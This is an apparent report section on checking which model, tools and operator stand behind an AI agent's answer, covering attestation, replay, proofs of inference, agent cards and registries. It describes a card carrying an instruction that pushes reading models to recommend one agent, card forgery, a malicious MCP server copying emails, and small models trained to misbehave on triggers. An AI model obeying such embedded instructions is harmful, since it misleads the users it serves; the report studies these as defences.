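An auditor could solve this by reading the code in confidence, building the program from it, and publishing the resulting hash with a report. The pharmacist would then rely on the auditor, whose report would cover only that exact version. Changing one line produces a new hash, so a company that updates its agent weekly would need weekly audits or would have to keep the audited part small. Jin and colleagues took the second approach, making their wrapper's code public and keeping the agent inside it private.

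In Jin and colleagues' design, a private agent that can run commands inside the protected area may be able to bypass the guardrail without changing the measurement. To prevent this, they suggest letting developers load only instructions in ordinary language, with no executable code.

They also warn that proving the guardrail ran does not prove the answer is safe. One of their two guardrails, Llama Guard 3, recognised only 54% of the unsafe texts in their test. The other, a fact-checker called Loki, caught 81% of false statements, but 29% of the statements it called false were true. A malicious developer can also study a published guardrail until they find wording that gets past it. A pharmacist could therefore receive a false statement about gabapentin with valid proof that a fact-checker had approved it.

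### Physical attacks on trusted hardware

The method depends on the signing key staying inside the chip. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, a physical attack that extracted attestation keys from fully updated Intel servers and also broke protections on AMD's. A host with such a key can falsely attest that any program is running in protected hardware. Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to resist physical attacks of this kind.

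The attack requires physical access to the machine. A host who rents a server from a cloud company doesn't have that access, so the pharmacist needs to trust the company's staff and the security of its premises. But a host who owns the server does have it, and the attestation was supposed to guard against cheating by the host. The pharmacist should therefore find out where the machine is and who can open it. The signed document may not include this information.

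### Running the model again

Replay can check which model produced an answer without special hardware. The host records the model's input, and a verifier later runs the declared model on the same input and compares the outputs. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) describes a system in which each agent has a certificate that names its model and declares how repeatable the model's output is. For each interaction, the system logs the model version, the seed for the model's random choices, and hashes of the input and output. The sender signs the input's hash, so the agent can't substitute an easier question afterwards.

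If the certificate promises full repeatability, the two outputs have to be identical. Otherwise they have to be similar enough by this measure:

match = (positions with the same character in both texts) ÷ (length of the longer text)

The measure is very sensitive to wording. "Wait 14 days." and "Wait for 14 days." mean the same thing, but they score 5 ÷ 17, or 0.29, because only the first five characters line up. "Wait 16 days." gives different advice from "Wait 14 days." but scores 0.92 because only one character differs.

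Zhou ran nine models repeatedly on the same prompts, with the setting that normally makes them least random:

| Model | Average match between its own runs |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.987 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.823 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.701 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.617 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.528 |
| Grok 4 | 0.402 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.392 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.225 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.169 |

Outputs from different models had an average match of 0.114. Replay would work well for Claude Haiku 4.5, but outputs from two genuine runs of Kimi K2.5 differ from each other almost as much as they differ from the output of another company's model. All nine models are now old, and newer ones may behave differently.

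Zhou proposes a similarity threshold of 0.98 for agents that write code and 0.10 for agents that write prose. The prose threshold is too low, because different models average 0.114 and so an average substitute would pass. The paper mistakenly describes that average as well below the threshold. In a later analysis the best threshold was 0.146, but even then the pass rate for honest reruns was only 57 percentage points higher than for substitutes. For example, if 90% of honest reruns passed, 33% of substitutes would too. Zhou therefore combines four measures of similarity and flags an answer if any is too low, which should catch more substitutes but also raise more false alarms.

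Repeated tests give a stronger result. If a host's model passes *n* independent tests, then with 99% confidence the share of similar questions on which it would fail is at most

1 − 0.01^(1/*n*)

That comes to about 9% after 50 tests and 2% after 200. The tests must be so similar to ordinary questions that the host can't treat them differently. A model fails only when its text differs enough, so one that changed 14 days to 16 could pass every time.

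In a separate experiment, Zhou trained three small open models to misbehave when given certain triggers, then tested whether replay could detect the change. Detection rates were at least 90% in all 357 combinations of settings, because the training had also altered the models' ordinary answers.

The verifier also needs access to the declared model. Anyone with enough hardware can download and run an open model, but a closed model is available only through the company that runs it. If that company always substituted the same cheaper model, it would reproduce its own output perfectly. Replay through the official service can therefore expose a dishonest reseller but not a dishonest developer, and it stops working when the developer retires the model.

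If the pharmacist's agent consulted a second agent, replaying the first shows only that it handled the second agent's reply as its declared model would. Zhou proves more generally that one agent that nobody can replay breaks the chain of verification for every agent after it, even if the later agents can be replayed.

### Tools added without notice

An agent's abilities can change even when its model and code stay the same. Many agents pick up new tools while running, for example from an MCP server. If the pharmacist's agent had permission to search DailyMed and then acquired the "label expert" that answers from memory, a hash of its program would still match because the program would be unchanged. Zhou makes this criticism of Binding Agent ID, Lin and colleagues' proposed system without a notary.

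Zhou proposes putting a hash of the complete tool list into the agent's certificate. The list gives each tool's identifier, version, permissions and a hash of its code. Before the agent uses a protected service, a checker hashes the current list and compares the result with the hash in the certificate. Adding, removing or altering a tool changes the hash, and the agent loses access until a person or organisation approves the new list. A new question or a longer conversation doesn't affect the hash. All the checks together added about 0.6 milliseconds to a tool call that typically takes 50 to 500 milliseconds.

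For a tool whose code is secret, the list has only a hash of its public description. The company behind a search tool could replace its database with a language model without changing the description, and the check would still pass. The check also doesn't verify that the submitted list is the one in use, so a dishonest host could submit the approved list while using another. Running the checker in trusted hardware and passing every tool call through it would prevent that substitution.

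### Proving the computation

A zero-knowledge proof could tie an answer to a model without special hardware or a copy of the model, but speed has been the obstacle. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM, a system from 2024, took 388 seconds to prove one run of Llama 2 with 7 billion weights. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), published on 2 November, introduced FlashProve, a much faster open-source system. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, reports that it proves the output of Llama 4 Maverick, an open model with 400 billion weights, at 110 tokens per second on one Nvidia H100 processor. No proof for a larger model appears to have been published by late 2026. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts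 FlashProve's overhead at 70 to 95 times what running the model alone requires. In August, Allen and colleagues had still described the overhead for the largest models as several orders of magnitude too high.

Proving that an answer came from Llama 4 Maverick is easier than the model's size suggests, because it uses only about 17 billion of its weights for each token. *Sable* (2026), which compares several proof systems, reports that FlashProve takes 0.56 trillionths of a second per active weight per token, while zkLLM takes 30.2 trillionths on an older processor.

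The proof has to cover everything the model reads as well as what it writes. A 64 KB drug label is roughly 16,000 tokens, so at 110 tokens per second the proof would take almost two and a half minutes. It would probably take longer, because the published speed is for texts of 1,024 tokens, and relating each token to the earlier ones takes more work as the text gets longer. The pharmacist could read the answer straight away and receive the proof later. A host could also prove only disputed answers, if it had kept the records.

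Another way to save time is to prove only part of the computation. In *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), the host first commits to the values passed between parts of the model, then proves a few parts chosen at random. With TinyLlama, a small open model, proving seven of the 47 parts took 22% as long as proving them all. Five of the seven were chosen at random from 45 candidates, so a host that tampered with only one of those 45 would have a one-in-nine chance of being caught. A host that ran an entirely different model would almost certainly be caught, because most or all of the parts would be wrong.

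Song raises another problem with FlashProve and similar systems. They prove the calculations of a version of the model that uses whole numbers, while commercial services use floating-point numbers, which the processor rounds at each step. The tiny differences can add up over a long text, or change which word is chosen when two are almost equally likely. An honest host would then be unable to prove the answer it gave.

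Song's own system, FlashProve-Next, checks random samples of the real floating-point calculation and allows for rounding. At its default settings, a host can falsify just under half of the computation and pass every time. The thresholds are adjustable, but stricter ones need more samples. The system is also at an early stage, and one proof for a model with 0.6 billion weights took 450 seconds of processor time.

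Song states that the system does not guarantee that tool outputs are true. A model that runs correctly on Redpharm's 2021 interaction table can still give the pharmacist a misleading answer, and attestation and replay wouldn't reveal that either. To catch a host that feeds the right model a false label, the verifier also has to compare the proven input with a web proof or a signed document.

### Certifying that an action follows a policy

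The checks so far concern the program that produced an answer. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (Gabbay, 2026) proposes certifying the result instead. Somebody writes a policy as a precise logical statement, and the agent must attach a proof that its action satisfies the policy before another system will accept the action. The receiving system doesn't need to know which model chose the action or trust the agent's host.

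Gabbay turns each policy into arithmetic, so that the result is zero if the action complies and positive if it doesn't. "*a* equals *b*" becomes (*a* − *b*)². "And" becomes addition, because a sum of such terms is zero only if they all are, and "or" becomes multiplication. Suppose a policy requires that the waiting time in the answer equal the one in the label, and that the label be the current version:

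(days in answer − days in label)² + (version used − current version)²

An agent that correctly copies 14 days from version 3 when version 4 is current scores 0 for the copying and 1 for the outdated version. The total is 1, so no valid proof exists and the receiving system rejects the answer. With version 4, the total is 0. The proof can be zero-knowledge, so a hospital could show that a prescription met its rules without revealing the patient's record. Gabbay sets out the mathematics and leaves measuring performance to later work.

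The example works because somebody has already reduced the label to numbers and supplied the current version from a trusted place. A formula for "the answer rests on a good source" is much harder to write. Whether a source is good depends on who is entitled to speak on the question, and a formula can only look that up in a list made by people. The record of a single run also can't show that the agent used the source to produce its answer. Judging whether a paraphrase fairly represents a warning requires interpreting its meaning, and if the policy relies on a language model for this, the certificate shows only that the model's output was "yes". Gabbay acknowledges that a certificate can't show that the policy was the right one.

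A developer could certify something narrower, for instance that every quotation in the answer appears word for word in a file with a valid GPO signature. An agent could satisfy that policy by quoting a provision that Congress has since repealed.

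## How can others tell who an agent is, beyond what it says about itself?

Proof that the declared model and code produced an answer does not show who runs them. Suppose the pharmacist's agent looks for help with the oxycodone question and finds an agent called FDA Label Assistant at the made-up address fda-labels.example. Its description presents it as FDA's official drug label service. Under A2A, that description comes from the agent card, which the agent's provider writes.

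### What an agent card contains

A provider publishes the card as a small file at a fixed place on its website, so any agent that knows the domain name can find it. Version 1.0 of A2A defines 14 fields for this file and requires eight of them, according to Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026), in *We Have All the Cards*:

- the agent's name and a description of it;
- its version number and the addresses where it takes requests;
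- its technical capabilities, and the formats it normally accepts and returns;
- its skills, each with a description.

The six optional fields cover the organisation that provides the agent, links to documentation and an icon, two kinds of login details, and signatures. A card can therefore be valid without naming any organisation, and nothing in the format stops a stranger from typing "FDA" into the provider field.

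To sign a card, the provider's software puts it into a standard form, with the fields in a fixed order and no spare spaces, so the same content always produces the same bytes. It signs those bytes and notes which key it used and where to download it. The reader's software fetches the key, puts the card into the same form and checks the signature.

*A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) describes an attack in which someone copies a trusted card and changes only the address that receives the work. The original signature would no longer match the altered card, but the attacker can delete that signature or replace it with one made with a key from the attacker's own website. Software reading the card catches this only if it requires a signature and already has a record of whose key to expect. The official software kits for A2A include the signature check, but developers have to add it to their programs.

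A valid signature on FDA Label Assistant's card would thus show that the holder of a certain key wrote the card, but not that the key belongs to FDA or that the description is true.

### Searching 36 million domains for cards

To see what real cards contain, Guirao Aguilera and colleagues looked for them in the fixed place on 36.1 million registered domains. They found 310 valid cards, or about one for every 116,000 domains. That is very few, given that the Agentic AI Foundation says more than 150 organisations support the protocol. But many companies probably keep their cards on internal networks or subdomains that the search did not cover.

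Two people independently read all 310 cards and agreed on 300. After discussing the rest, they judged 282 harmless, 27 suspicious and one malicious. The malicious card was for a cryptocurrency agent called Einstein, and its description contained an instruction for readers to make Einstein their top recommendation. The reviewers judged only the text, and nobody tested whether the agents did what their cards described.

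Guirao Aguilera and colleagues sorted possible manipulations into ten kinds. Some push the model reading the card to choose an agent, for instance with inflated performance figures or embedded instructions. Others misdescribe what the agent does or help bad text get past automatic checks. They then designed a checker that verifies the card's format, applies fixed rules to it, and passes the text to a separate language model, the judge. The judge has no tools, so it can do little harm if the card misleads it.

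They tried nine models as the judge, on three collections. The first was the 310 real cards. For the second, they took 60 of the harmless real cards and made ten altered versions of each, one for every kind of manipulation. The third had 260 manipulated cards that Claude Sonnet 4.6 had written. The table gives the results for six of the judges:

| Judge | Untrustworthy real cards caught (of 28) | Harmless real cards flagged (of 282) | Altered cards caught (of 600) | Unaltered originals flagged (of 60) | Invented cards caught (of 260) |
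|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89.3% | 5.0% | 97.0% | 1.7% | 92.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 25.9% | 91.0% | 5.0% | 81.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 100% | 28.4% | 92.3% | 6.7% | 86.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 45.7% | 88.0% | 15.0% | 81.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 82.1% | 0.7% | 68.8% | 0% | 70.8% |
| Mistral Nemo | 96.4% | 14.9% | 33.7% | 5.0% | 25.8% |

The paper's headline result is GPT-5.5's 97.0% with 1.7% false alarms, but that false-alarm rate comes from one card out of 60. The researchers drew those 60 at random from the 282 harmless real cards, so each judge should have similar false-alarm rates on both sets. Based on its rate on the full set, Claude Opus 4.8 should have raised about 16 false alarms among the 60, but it raised only three. Chance is very unlikely to explain this, and several other judges show the same gap. The larger sample seems more reliable,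 and on it GPT-5.5 raised 39 alarms, 14 of them false.

The experiments also don't measure how often a manipulated card would fool an agent choosing a partner. And because the judge sees only the card, it may find nothing wrong with a modest, well-written card for FDA Label Assistant, even if FDA doesn't know the agent exists.

### A fake Postmark server

The same thing has already happened with MCP servers, which also describe themselves to the agents that use them. Postmark sends emails for other businesses' software. In September 2025, somebody published a package called "postmark-mcp" on npm, a public library of JavaScript code. It looked like Postmark's own server, and it did send emails. Postmark says it was not involved with the package and had never published an MCP server on npm.

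The first 15 versions of the postmark-mcp package were clean, but version 1.0.16 secretly sent a copy of every email to an outside server. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the upload to 15 September and the harmful version to 17 September, and credits the security company Koi Security with the discovery. A developer who carefully read the code on the first day would have found nothing wrong with it. Checking Postmark's official documentation would have been more useful, because it didn't list the package.

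Other impostors have relied on small differences in names. The official MCP server for GitHub has an npm name that begins with its publisher's prefix. OSV's *MAL-2026-5479*, a record in a database of malicious packages, describes a package that used a similar name without the prefix and sent out details of the user's computer as soon as it was installed. Directories offer little protection. The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026) reports that the company OX Security surveyed 15,465 listed MCP servers and found that the marketplaces did no vetting.

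### Five questions behind "who"

Postmark's customers needed to know who had published the software, but someone who sends a task to a running agent needs to know more. In *InterSAGE*, Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026) distinguish between an agent's developer, its code, its operator and the setting in which it runs, and point out that familiar credentials each cover only part of this. A website certificate ties a key to a domain name. OAuth, the standard behind buttons that let one app use your account in another, shows that a user has authorised an application. Certificates for individual running programs, which large companies use inside their own networks, don't identify who wrote the code.

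If an agent from the pharmacist's hospital contacts another agent, "who is this?" could mean any of five questions:

| Question | Example of an answer | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Which software? | Version 2.1 of a label-search program | A hash of the code, and proof that this code ran |
| Which running copy? | The copy on the pharmacy's server | A key that only this copy holds |
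| Which operator? | The hospital | A domain name, or a credential for the organisation |
| For which person? | The pharmacist on duty | A statement signed by the pharmacist or the hospital |
| With what permission? | To read labels, but not to order drugs | A signed permission that lists what it covers |

The answers can change separately. The hospital can update the software without changing the operator, and the pharmacist on duty changes every few hours. Zou and colleagues propose a single identity card with separate signatures for the developer, code, operator and setting, so that someone who breaks into the operator's systems can't pass off different code as the developer's. They present a design and leave security proofs and performance tests to later work.

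FDA Label Assistant raises the question about the operator. Several systems try to answer that question with something firmer than a card.

### Control of a domain name

The Agent Name Service (ANS) ties each agent to a domain name. *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (Courtney, Narajala and colleagues, 2026), an Internet-Draft that expires on 15 October 2026, describes its second version. The project joined the Linux Foundation on 10 November, and the specifications are still labelled drafts on its website (Agent Name Service, *Verifiable identity for AI agents*). GoDaddy, which sells domain names and employs one of the draft's authors, already runs an implementation.

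If FDA wanted to register a real label agent at a hypothetical address, labels.fda.gov, the process would go like this:

1. FDA sends a registration authority the domain name, a version number such as 1.0.0, the address where the agent takes requests, and a request for a certificate.
2. The authority asks FDA to publish a certain value on the website or in the domain's directory records. Only somebody who controls the domain can do this.
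3. The agent receives two certificates. One comes from an ordinary certificate authority and covers the domain. The other comes from a private authority and covers the domain together with the version number.
4. FDA adds some records, which the registration authority has prepared, to the domain's directory entries.
5. The registration authority enters the registration in a transparency log. Later versions and cancellations go into the same log.
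6. Before another agent connects, it checks as much of this as the risk warrants. The Bronze level covers the certificates. Silver adds a comparison with certificate data in the directory records, and Gold adds the log.

The result shows that whoever registered the agent controlled the domain, and it records which version they declared and when. It doesn't show that the declared version is the one now running. Courtney and colleagues worry about a supplier who passes a security audit and then quietly changes the model. Under ANS, the supplier has to register the change as a new version, but their certificate stays valid if they don't. The draft's monitoring service compares the directory records and the agent's published description with the log, and neither comparison would reveal a different model.

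Their main example has a similar weakness. A company's payment agent has to send $50,000 to a supplier's agent, and an impostor has set up a domain similar to the supplier's, with a valid certificate. But the impostor controls that domain, so it can pass all six steps and reach Gold. FDA Label Assistant could also earn a genuine Gold rating, which would prove only that its operator controls fda-labels.example.

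ANS helps if the pharmacist's agent already knows that FDA's domain is fda.gov, because an agent registered under that domain would have a very strong claim to speak for FDA. But if an honest contractor ran a label agent for FDA on its own domain, that agent would fail a check for fda.gov.

The original proposal, *Agent Name Service (ANS)* (2025), required the registration authority to validate the legal entity behind each agent. In the second version, evidence about the organisation is optional, and Courtney and colleagues say they set the minimum requirements low on purpose. This makes registration much easier to automate, but an agent can now register without proving which legal entity is behind it, which is what the payment agent most needed to know.

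Domains also change owners. The registration authority repeats its check at every renewal and new version, and has to cancel the old registration if it finds somebody else has taken control. An impostor who buys a lapsed domain could still use its reputation until the next check.

### A credential for the organisation

An ANS registration can include a Legal Entity Identifier (LEI), a 20-character code that identifies an organisation under an international standard. The bodies that issue LEIs check the organisation's details against official records. An LEI stays the same whichever domain the organisation uses, so it could cover the honest contractor's case.

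LEIs are public, so anyone can copy one into a form. For a platform that registers an agent on a client's behalf and enters the client's LEI, Courtney and colleagues suggest that the client sign a credential authorising the platform, so that anyone can check the authorisation. FDA Label Assistant could copy an LEI but could not produce its owner's signature. But if the agent belonged to a newly founded company called FDA Labels Ltd, with a genuine LEI of its own, every check would succeed, and a program that looked only for a valid LEI would let it through.

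Know Your Agent Operating System (KYA-OS) is built around signed credentials. According to Decentralized Identity Foundation's *DIF and Vouched Advance Agentic Identity with KYA-OS* (2026), the identity company Vouched donated the design to an industry group in March 2026. Each agent has an identifier that others can check cryptographically. A credential is a statement about the holder of such an identifier, signed by its issuer. A hospital could issue one stating that an agent works for the pharmacist on duty and may read drug labels but not order drugs. In early demonstrations, agents bought goods for shoppers, and the seller could check which agent was acting, for whom and with what permission. KYA-OS therefore addresses the last two questions in the table, which can't be answered from a domain name.

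KYA-OS has three levels. The first uses existing login systems, the second requires full identifier checks, signed permissions and a way to cancel those permissions, and the third adds permanent audit records. If an agent is described only as supporting KYA-OS, users can't tell which level it meets.

To support an agent's claim to speak for FDA, FDA would have to issue a credential that names the agent's key and states what the agent may do in FDA's name. The operator of fda-labels.example couldn't forge it, and an honest contractor could obtain one. But the pharmacist's software would still have to identify FDA's own key, and the obvious place for FDA to publish that key is its website. The credential would then still depend on FDA's domain name, although it could cover agents that run on other domains.

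### A registry's signature

A third party can also vouch for agents by admitting them to a list. A2A has no standard registry, so developers choose one or build their own. *A Scalable Trust Discovery Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a hierarchy in which a root body approves registries, registries admit agents, and search services look for agents with the right skills. The paper's lead institution is China's domain registry centre.

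Each registry has a fixed ending, which it adds to the agent's existing name:

full name = existing name + registry's ending

An agent from abc.com that joins the registry atiagent.cn becomes abc.com.atiagent.cn. The ending identifies the registry that admitted the agent, and others can check with the root body that the registry is approved. The registry's checks depend on the kind of name. For a domain, it checks control of the domain. For other names, it may rely on another platform's check, ask the agent to prove that it holds a key, or review the organisation. Holding a key doesn't establish who the holder is, so a verifier has to know the registry's rules as well as its signature.

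If the registry checks only control of the domain, FDA Label Assistant can join as fda-labels.example.atiagent.cn. The pharmacist would learn nothing new about the operator from that registration. The combined name could also mislead people, because it starts with the part that looks familiar, but the registry whose domain comes at the end controls the whole name.

In a prototype, registering an agent took 58 milliseconds on average and finding one took 25, so speed is not an obstacle. The labels for levels of checking need more care because they mean different things in different systems. Zhang and colleagues and Courtney and colleagues both define three levels, but Zhang and colleagues put the transparency log in the second and the extra directory check in the third, while ANS reverses them. Passing the second level in one system therefore does not mean passing it in the other.

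### A name computed from the agent's parts

Grigor and colleagues take a different approach. In VET, an agent's name is the hash of its identity document, the list of its model, tools and expected proofs:

name = H(identity document)

The sample document is for a trading agent. It lists the model GPT-4o, the address of OpenAI's service, hashes of the code that builds the requests and reads the replies, and the public key of the notary whose signature a verifier should expect. For the price feed, it specifies a group of seven computers that have to agree on the data. Unlike an agent card, which describes only what an agent can do, this document contains everything a verifier needs to set up the checks.

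No authority has to issue such a name, and changing the model, a tool or the notary's key changes the name. A hospital that had tested a label agent could record the hash and use it later to check that it was dealing with the same design. Each answer would still need Grigor and colleagues' proofs to show that it came from that design.

The method has three drawbacks. Every update produces a new name, so an agent's good record doesn't carry over automatically. Anyone can run an agent from the same document, so the name doesn't identify the operator. And whoever writes the document chooses the notary, so the pharmacist, or somebody they trust, would have to read the document and judge whether the notary is independent.

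If the proofs are honest, FDA Label Assistant's document could show that the agent fetched text from openFDA and passed it to the declared model. It could not show that FDA runs the agent, even if the document's name field contained "FDA". If FDA did run such an agent, it could publish the hash on fda.gov, and the pharmacist would then have evidence of both the operator and the design.

### When a registry gives different answers

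All of these methods assume that the verifier sees the right record. A registry could leave out an agent it has on file, or give one hospital the agent's real address and another hospital a false one. Signatures don't prevent either problem, because a missing record has no signature to check and two contradictory records can both be validly signed.

Chandra (2026), in *Agent Discovery Corroboration*, proposes asking several registries the same question from several places and comparing the answers. This too is an Internet-Draft, dated August 2026 and due to expire on 28 February 2027, and Chandra has published open-source software for it. The software does the following:

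1. It asks every registry about the agent from each chosen region or network.
2. It classifies each answer as present, absent or error. A registry that fails to respond has not claimed that the agent doesn't exist, so the software leaves errors out of the comparison.
3. It compares the agent's address and key across the remaining answers, and notes any registry that lacks an agent that another one lists.
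4. It marks a disagreement as suspected at first, and as confirmed if the same disagreement is still there after a set waiting time. This allows for updates that reach some registries late.
5. It signs a record of the result, even when everything agrees, so that others can see that the check took place.

If fewer than two registries or places give a usable answer, the software reports that it has too little to compare.

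Some differences are legitimate, such as when a registry sends European users to a European server because of rules about where data may go. Chandra lets a registry declare in advance that, say, an agent's address varies by region. The registry can't use such a declaration to justify differences between types of customer, because an outsider can query it from another country but can't easily pose as a premium subscriber.

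Suppose two registries return these addresses for the same agent:

| | Asked from the US | Asked from Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Registry A | Address 1 | Address 2 |
| Registry B | Address 1 | Address 1 |

If registry A has not declared that its addresses vary by region, the software reports that A contradicts itself and leaves A's addresses out of the comparison with B. If A has declared this, the software compares the two registries separately for each country. They agree in the US but disagree in Germany, so the software also reports the German conflict. Without the separate comparison, A could declare a variation and then send German users to a forged address that the software never compared with B's.

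The verdict is "divergent" whether or not the registry declares the difference. This is a sensible precaution, since the registry writes its own declaration. But a registry that honestly sends Europeans to a European server will always look divergent when somebody checks it from both regions. A hospital that blocked every divergent agent would block honest ones, so it needs a policy for declared differences. Chandra leaves that policy to the user.

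A registry can also declare that it never varies its answers. A broken promise of this kind would be the most serious finding in the scheme, but the software may report it only with proof that the registry made the promise before it varied an answer. That proof requires an independently witnessed history of the registry's declarations, which the draft doesn't provide.

Comparison has limits that Chandra acknowledges:

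- Registries that copy from the same feed will repeat the same error, so their agreement counts for little.
- A registry that recognises the checker can give it honest answers and lie to everybody else.
- A registry can also lie in the same way to all of one hospital's computers while telling others the truth.
- The software can't notice that an agent is missing if nobody thought to ask about it.
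- Whoever runs the comparison could sign an invented result.

Several independent checkers would make some of these tricks harder. A public log of registries' answers would help more, because two hospitals could then discover that they had received different answers.

Agreement between registries also doesn't make a record true. If the operator of fda-labels.example registers it everywhere with the same address and key, comparing the registries will reveal no discrepancy.

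### Competence and honesty

An agent with a fully verified name can still misread a label or lie about it, as Courtney and colleagues accept. They limit ANS to establishing who an agent is, and leave two further layers to others: audits of how well the operator runs its systems, and scores based on the agent's past conduct. One could object that the pharmacist cares mainly about those two layers, and that a verified name will make a bad agent look respectable.

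The risk is real, particularly if software shows a "verified" badge without showing what was verified. But audits and scores have to be tied to a name that others can't use. If anyone can call their agent by the hospital's name, an impostor benefits from the hospital's good record, and complaints about the impostor hurt the hospital's reputation. Verifying the operator also gives the pharmacist someone to complain to, and perhaps sue, when an answer causes harm.

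A good record is stronger evidence when an operator can't easily drop a bad one. A domain name costs a few dollars, so a dishonest operator can abandon one and start again under another. Founding a company and obtaining an LEI takes more time and money, which should discourage some dishonest operators. A new operator with no record may still be honest.

A good record can also be misleading when the software changes. The fake Postmark server began copying emails after 15 clean versions. ANS keeps the domain the same across versions so that an agent's reputation can carry over, but an operator could use that reputation to spread a harmful update. With VET's names, the update would arrive under a new name, with no reputation, but so would every legitimate fix. A hospital could keep separate records for the operator and each version, and repeat its own tests before letting a new version answer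 questions about drugs.

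## Who is setting standards, and what would wide use cost?

A hospital can't yet order an agent that meets a finished standard for identity and sources, because most of the relevant standards are still drafts. Two IETF working groups do much of the drafting. The OAuth group maintains the OAuth standard for authorising apps, and the WIMSE (Workload Identity in Multi System Environments) group works on how running programs identify themselves to each other.

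The two groups held a joint session at the IETF's November meeting in San Francisco. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, the digital identity consultant Heather Flanagan (2026) describes a discussion there about whether an OAuth identifier refers to a piece of software or to one running copy of it. The difference matters when an agent creates a second agent to do part of a task, because it is unclear what a website needs to know about the second agent.

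### Adopted work and individual drafts

The file name of an IETF draft shows whether a working group has adopted it. Adopted drafts have "ietf" after "draft-", as in draft-ietf-wimse-aims, which proposes AIMS, an identity management system for AI agents. Individual drafts have an author's surname there instead, as in draft-hardt-oauth-aauth-protocol. An adopted draft can still change a great deal, and some never become standards.

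Two individual drafts are called AAuth, so a company that advertises support for AAuth could mean either one. According to Flanagan's *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?* (2026), Dick Hardt's version is now an input to work at the OpenID Foundation, another standards body, while Jonathan Rosenberg and Pat White's version would extend OAuth.

*Workload Authorization Grant* (Campbell, 2026), a draft whose authors include employees of Anthropic and OpenAI, proposes that an administrator tell a service once to trust the platform on which a company's agents run. New agents could then request access without anyone registering each one. The authors' employers don't change the draft's status, and according to the IETF's notice, it still has "no formal standing".

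### Standards for permission

Nearly all of this work helps a service decide what an agent may do. For example, many OAuth access tokens can be used by anyone who steals them. In September the OAuth group discussed a proposal to tie each token to a key that the agent's software would use to sign its web requests. Flanagan's *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* (2026) warns that discussion in the group does not make a proposal a standard.

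Two other IETF groups deal with AI and websites. Web Bot Auth is developing a way for automated visitors to prove who they are. AIPREF lets publishers state whether AI companies may use their content for training and other purposes. As Flanagan explains in *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards* (2026), AIPREF does not enforce these preferences or check whether anyone respects them.

DailyMed has little reason to check who reads a public label, but the pharmacist needs evidence of what DailyMed sent. The OAuth proposal uses HTTP Message Signatures, a published standard that also lets a server sign its replies. If DailyMed signed its replies this way, an agent could keep a verifiable copy of the label without needing a notary. The standard already exists, but it is harder to find a publisher willing to use it.

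The IETF's November session on Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT) came closer to the pharmacist's question. It was a "birds of a feather" session, where people discuss whether a topic deserves a working group. The 90-minute agenda covered the difference between logging and auditing, privacy, examples of use and a proposed charter, and excluded presentations of draft solutions. The session could therefore lead to a working group, but it could not adopt a format for agents' records.

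The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has also concentrated on identity. In August, Fisher (2026) argued in *Back to the Future* that AI agents need a strong identity foundation. Booth (2026) continued the series in October with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. The stated subjects of the series are identity, authentication and authorization. Both pieces are blog posts, so neither is binding.

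A task force of several organisations at the Decentralized Identity Foundation is refining KYA-OS and building prototypes. The foundation's director, Grace Rachmany, says centralized identity systems fail when agents from different organisations deal with each other.

Doug Cossa, chief information officer of the US intelligence community, wants a common system for identifying AI agents, at least within government. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reports on an August speech in which Cossa said that agents request, store and manipulate data just as people and devices do. Security policy had been moving towards giving each user as little access as possible, but companies and agencies now give agents everything they need to work independently. Cossa said success depended on starting with "a common identity system", which federal agencies did not yet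 have. Cossa's office planned to begin pilots in the fall.

Such an identity could help an agency decide whether an agent may open a secret database. An analyst reading the agent's report would still not know whether the agent had used that database.

Such standards also cover only the agents that take part. In *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for public service leaders, Loosemore (2026) recommends checking who runs an agent and what its user permitted. But some agents work in the user's own browser, where a website may not be able to tell them from the user. Loosemore therefore advises services to safeguard important actions, whoever performs them, with measures such as a spending cap, fresh confirmation and a way to undo the result.

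### What the law requires

No general law in the United States or the European Union appears to require proof of the sources behind an AI answer.

The closest European rule is probably Article 12 of the EU's AI Act (2024), which requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks, track the system's performance after it goes on sale, and monitor its operation. Companies that supply and use these systems must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months.

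The article lists specific log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd. Those logs have to show the start and end of each use, the database the system searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. For other systems, the article doesn't expressly require a list of every source consulted. It doesn't require signatures either, so a host could comply and still be able to alter its logs.

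Whether an agent is high-risk depends on its purpose. An agent that helps a judge research the law is generally high-risk, while the same agent in a law firm generally isn't. The pharmacist's agent might count as a medical device, depending on what its maker says it is for.

The EU has also postponed these duties, which were due to start in August 2026 for most of the systems concerned. An amendment described in The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) moves the start to 2 December 2027 for AI in fields such as education, hiring and justice, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Until then, a hospital that wants such logs has to ask for them in its contract. Most systems already on the market when the duties begin will be exempt unless their makers significantly change the design, so the delay may mean that some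 agents never have to comply.

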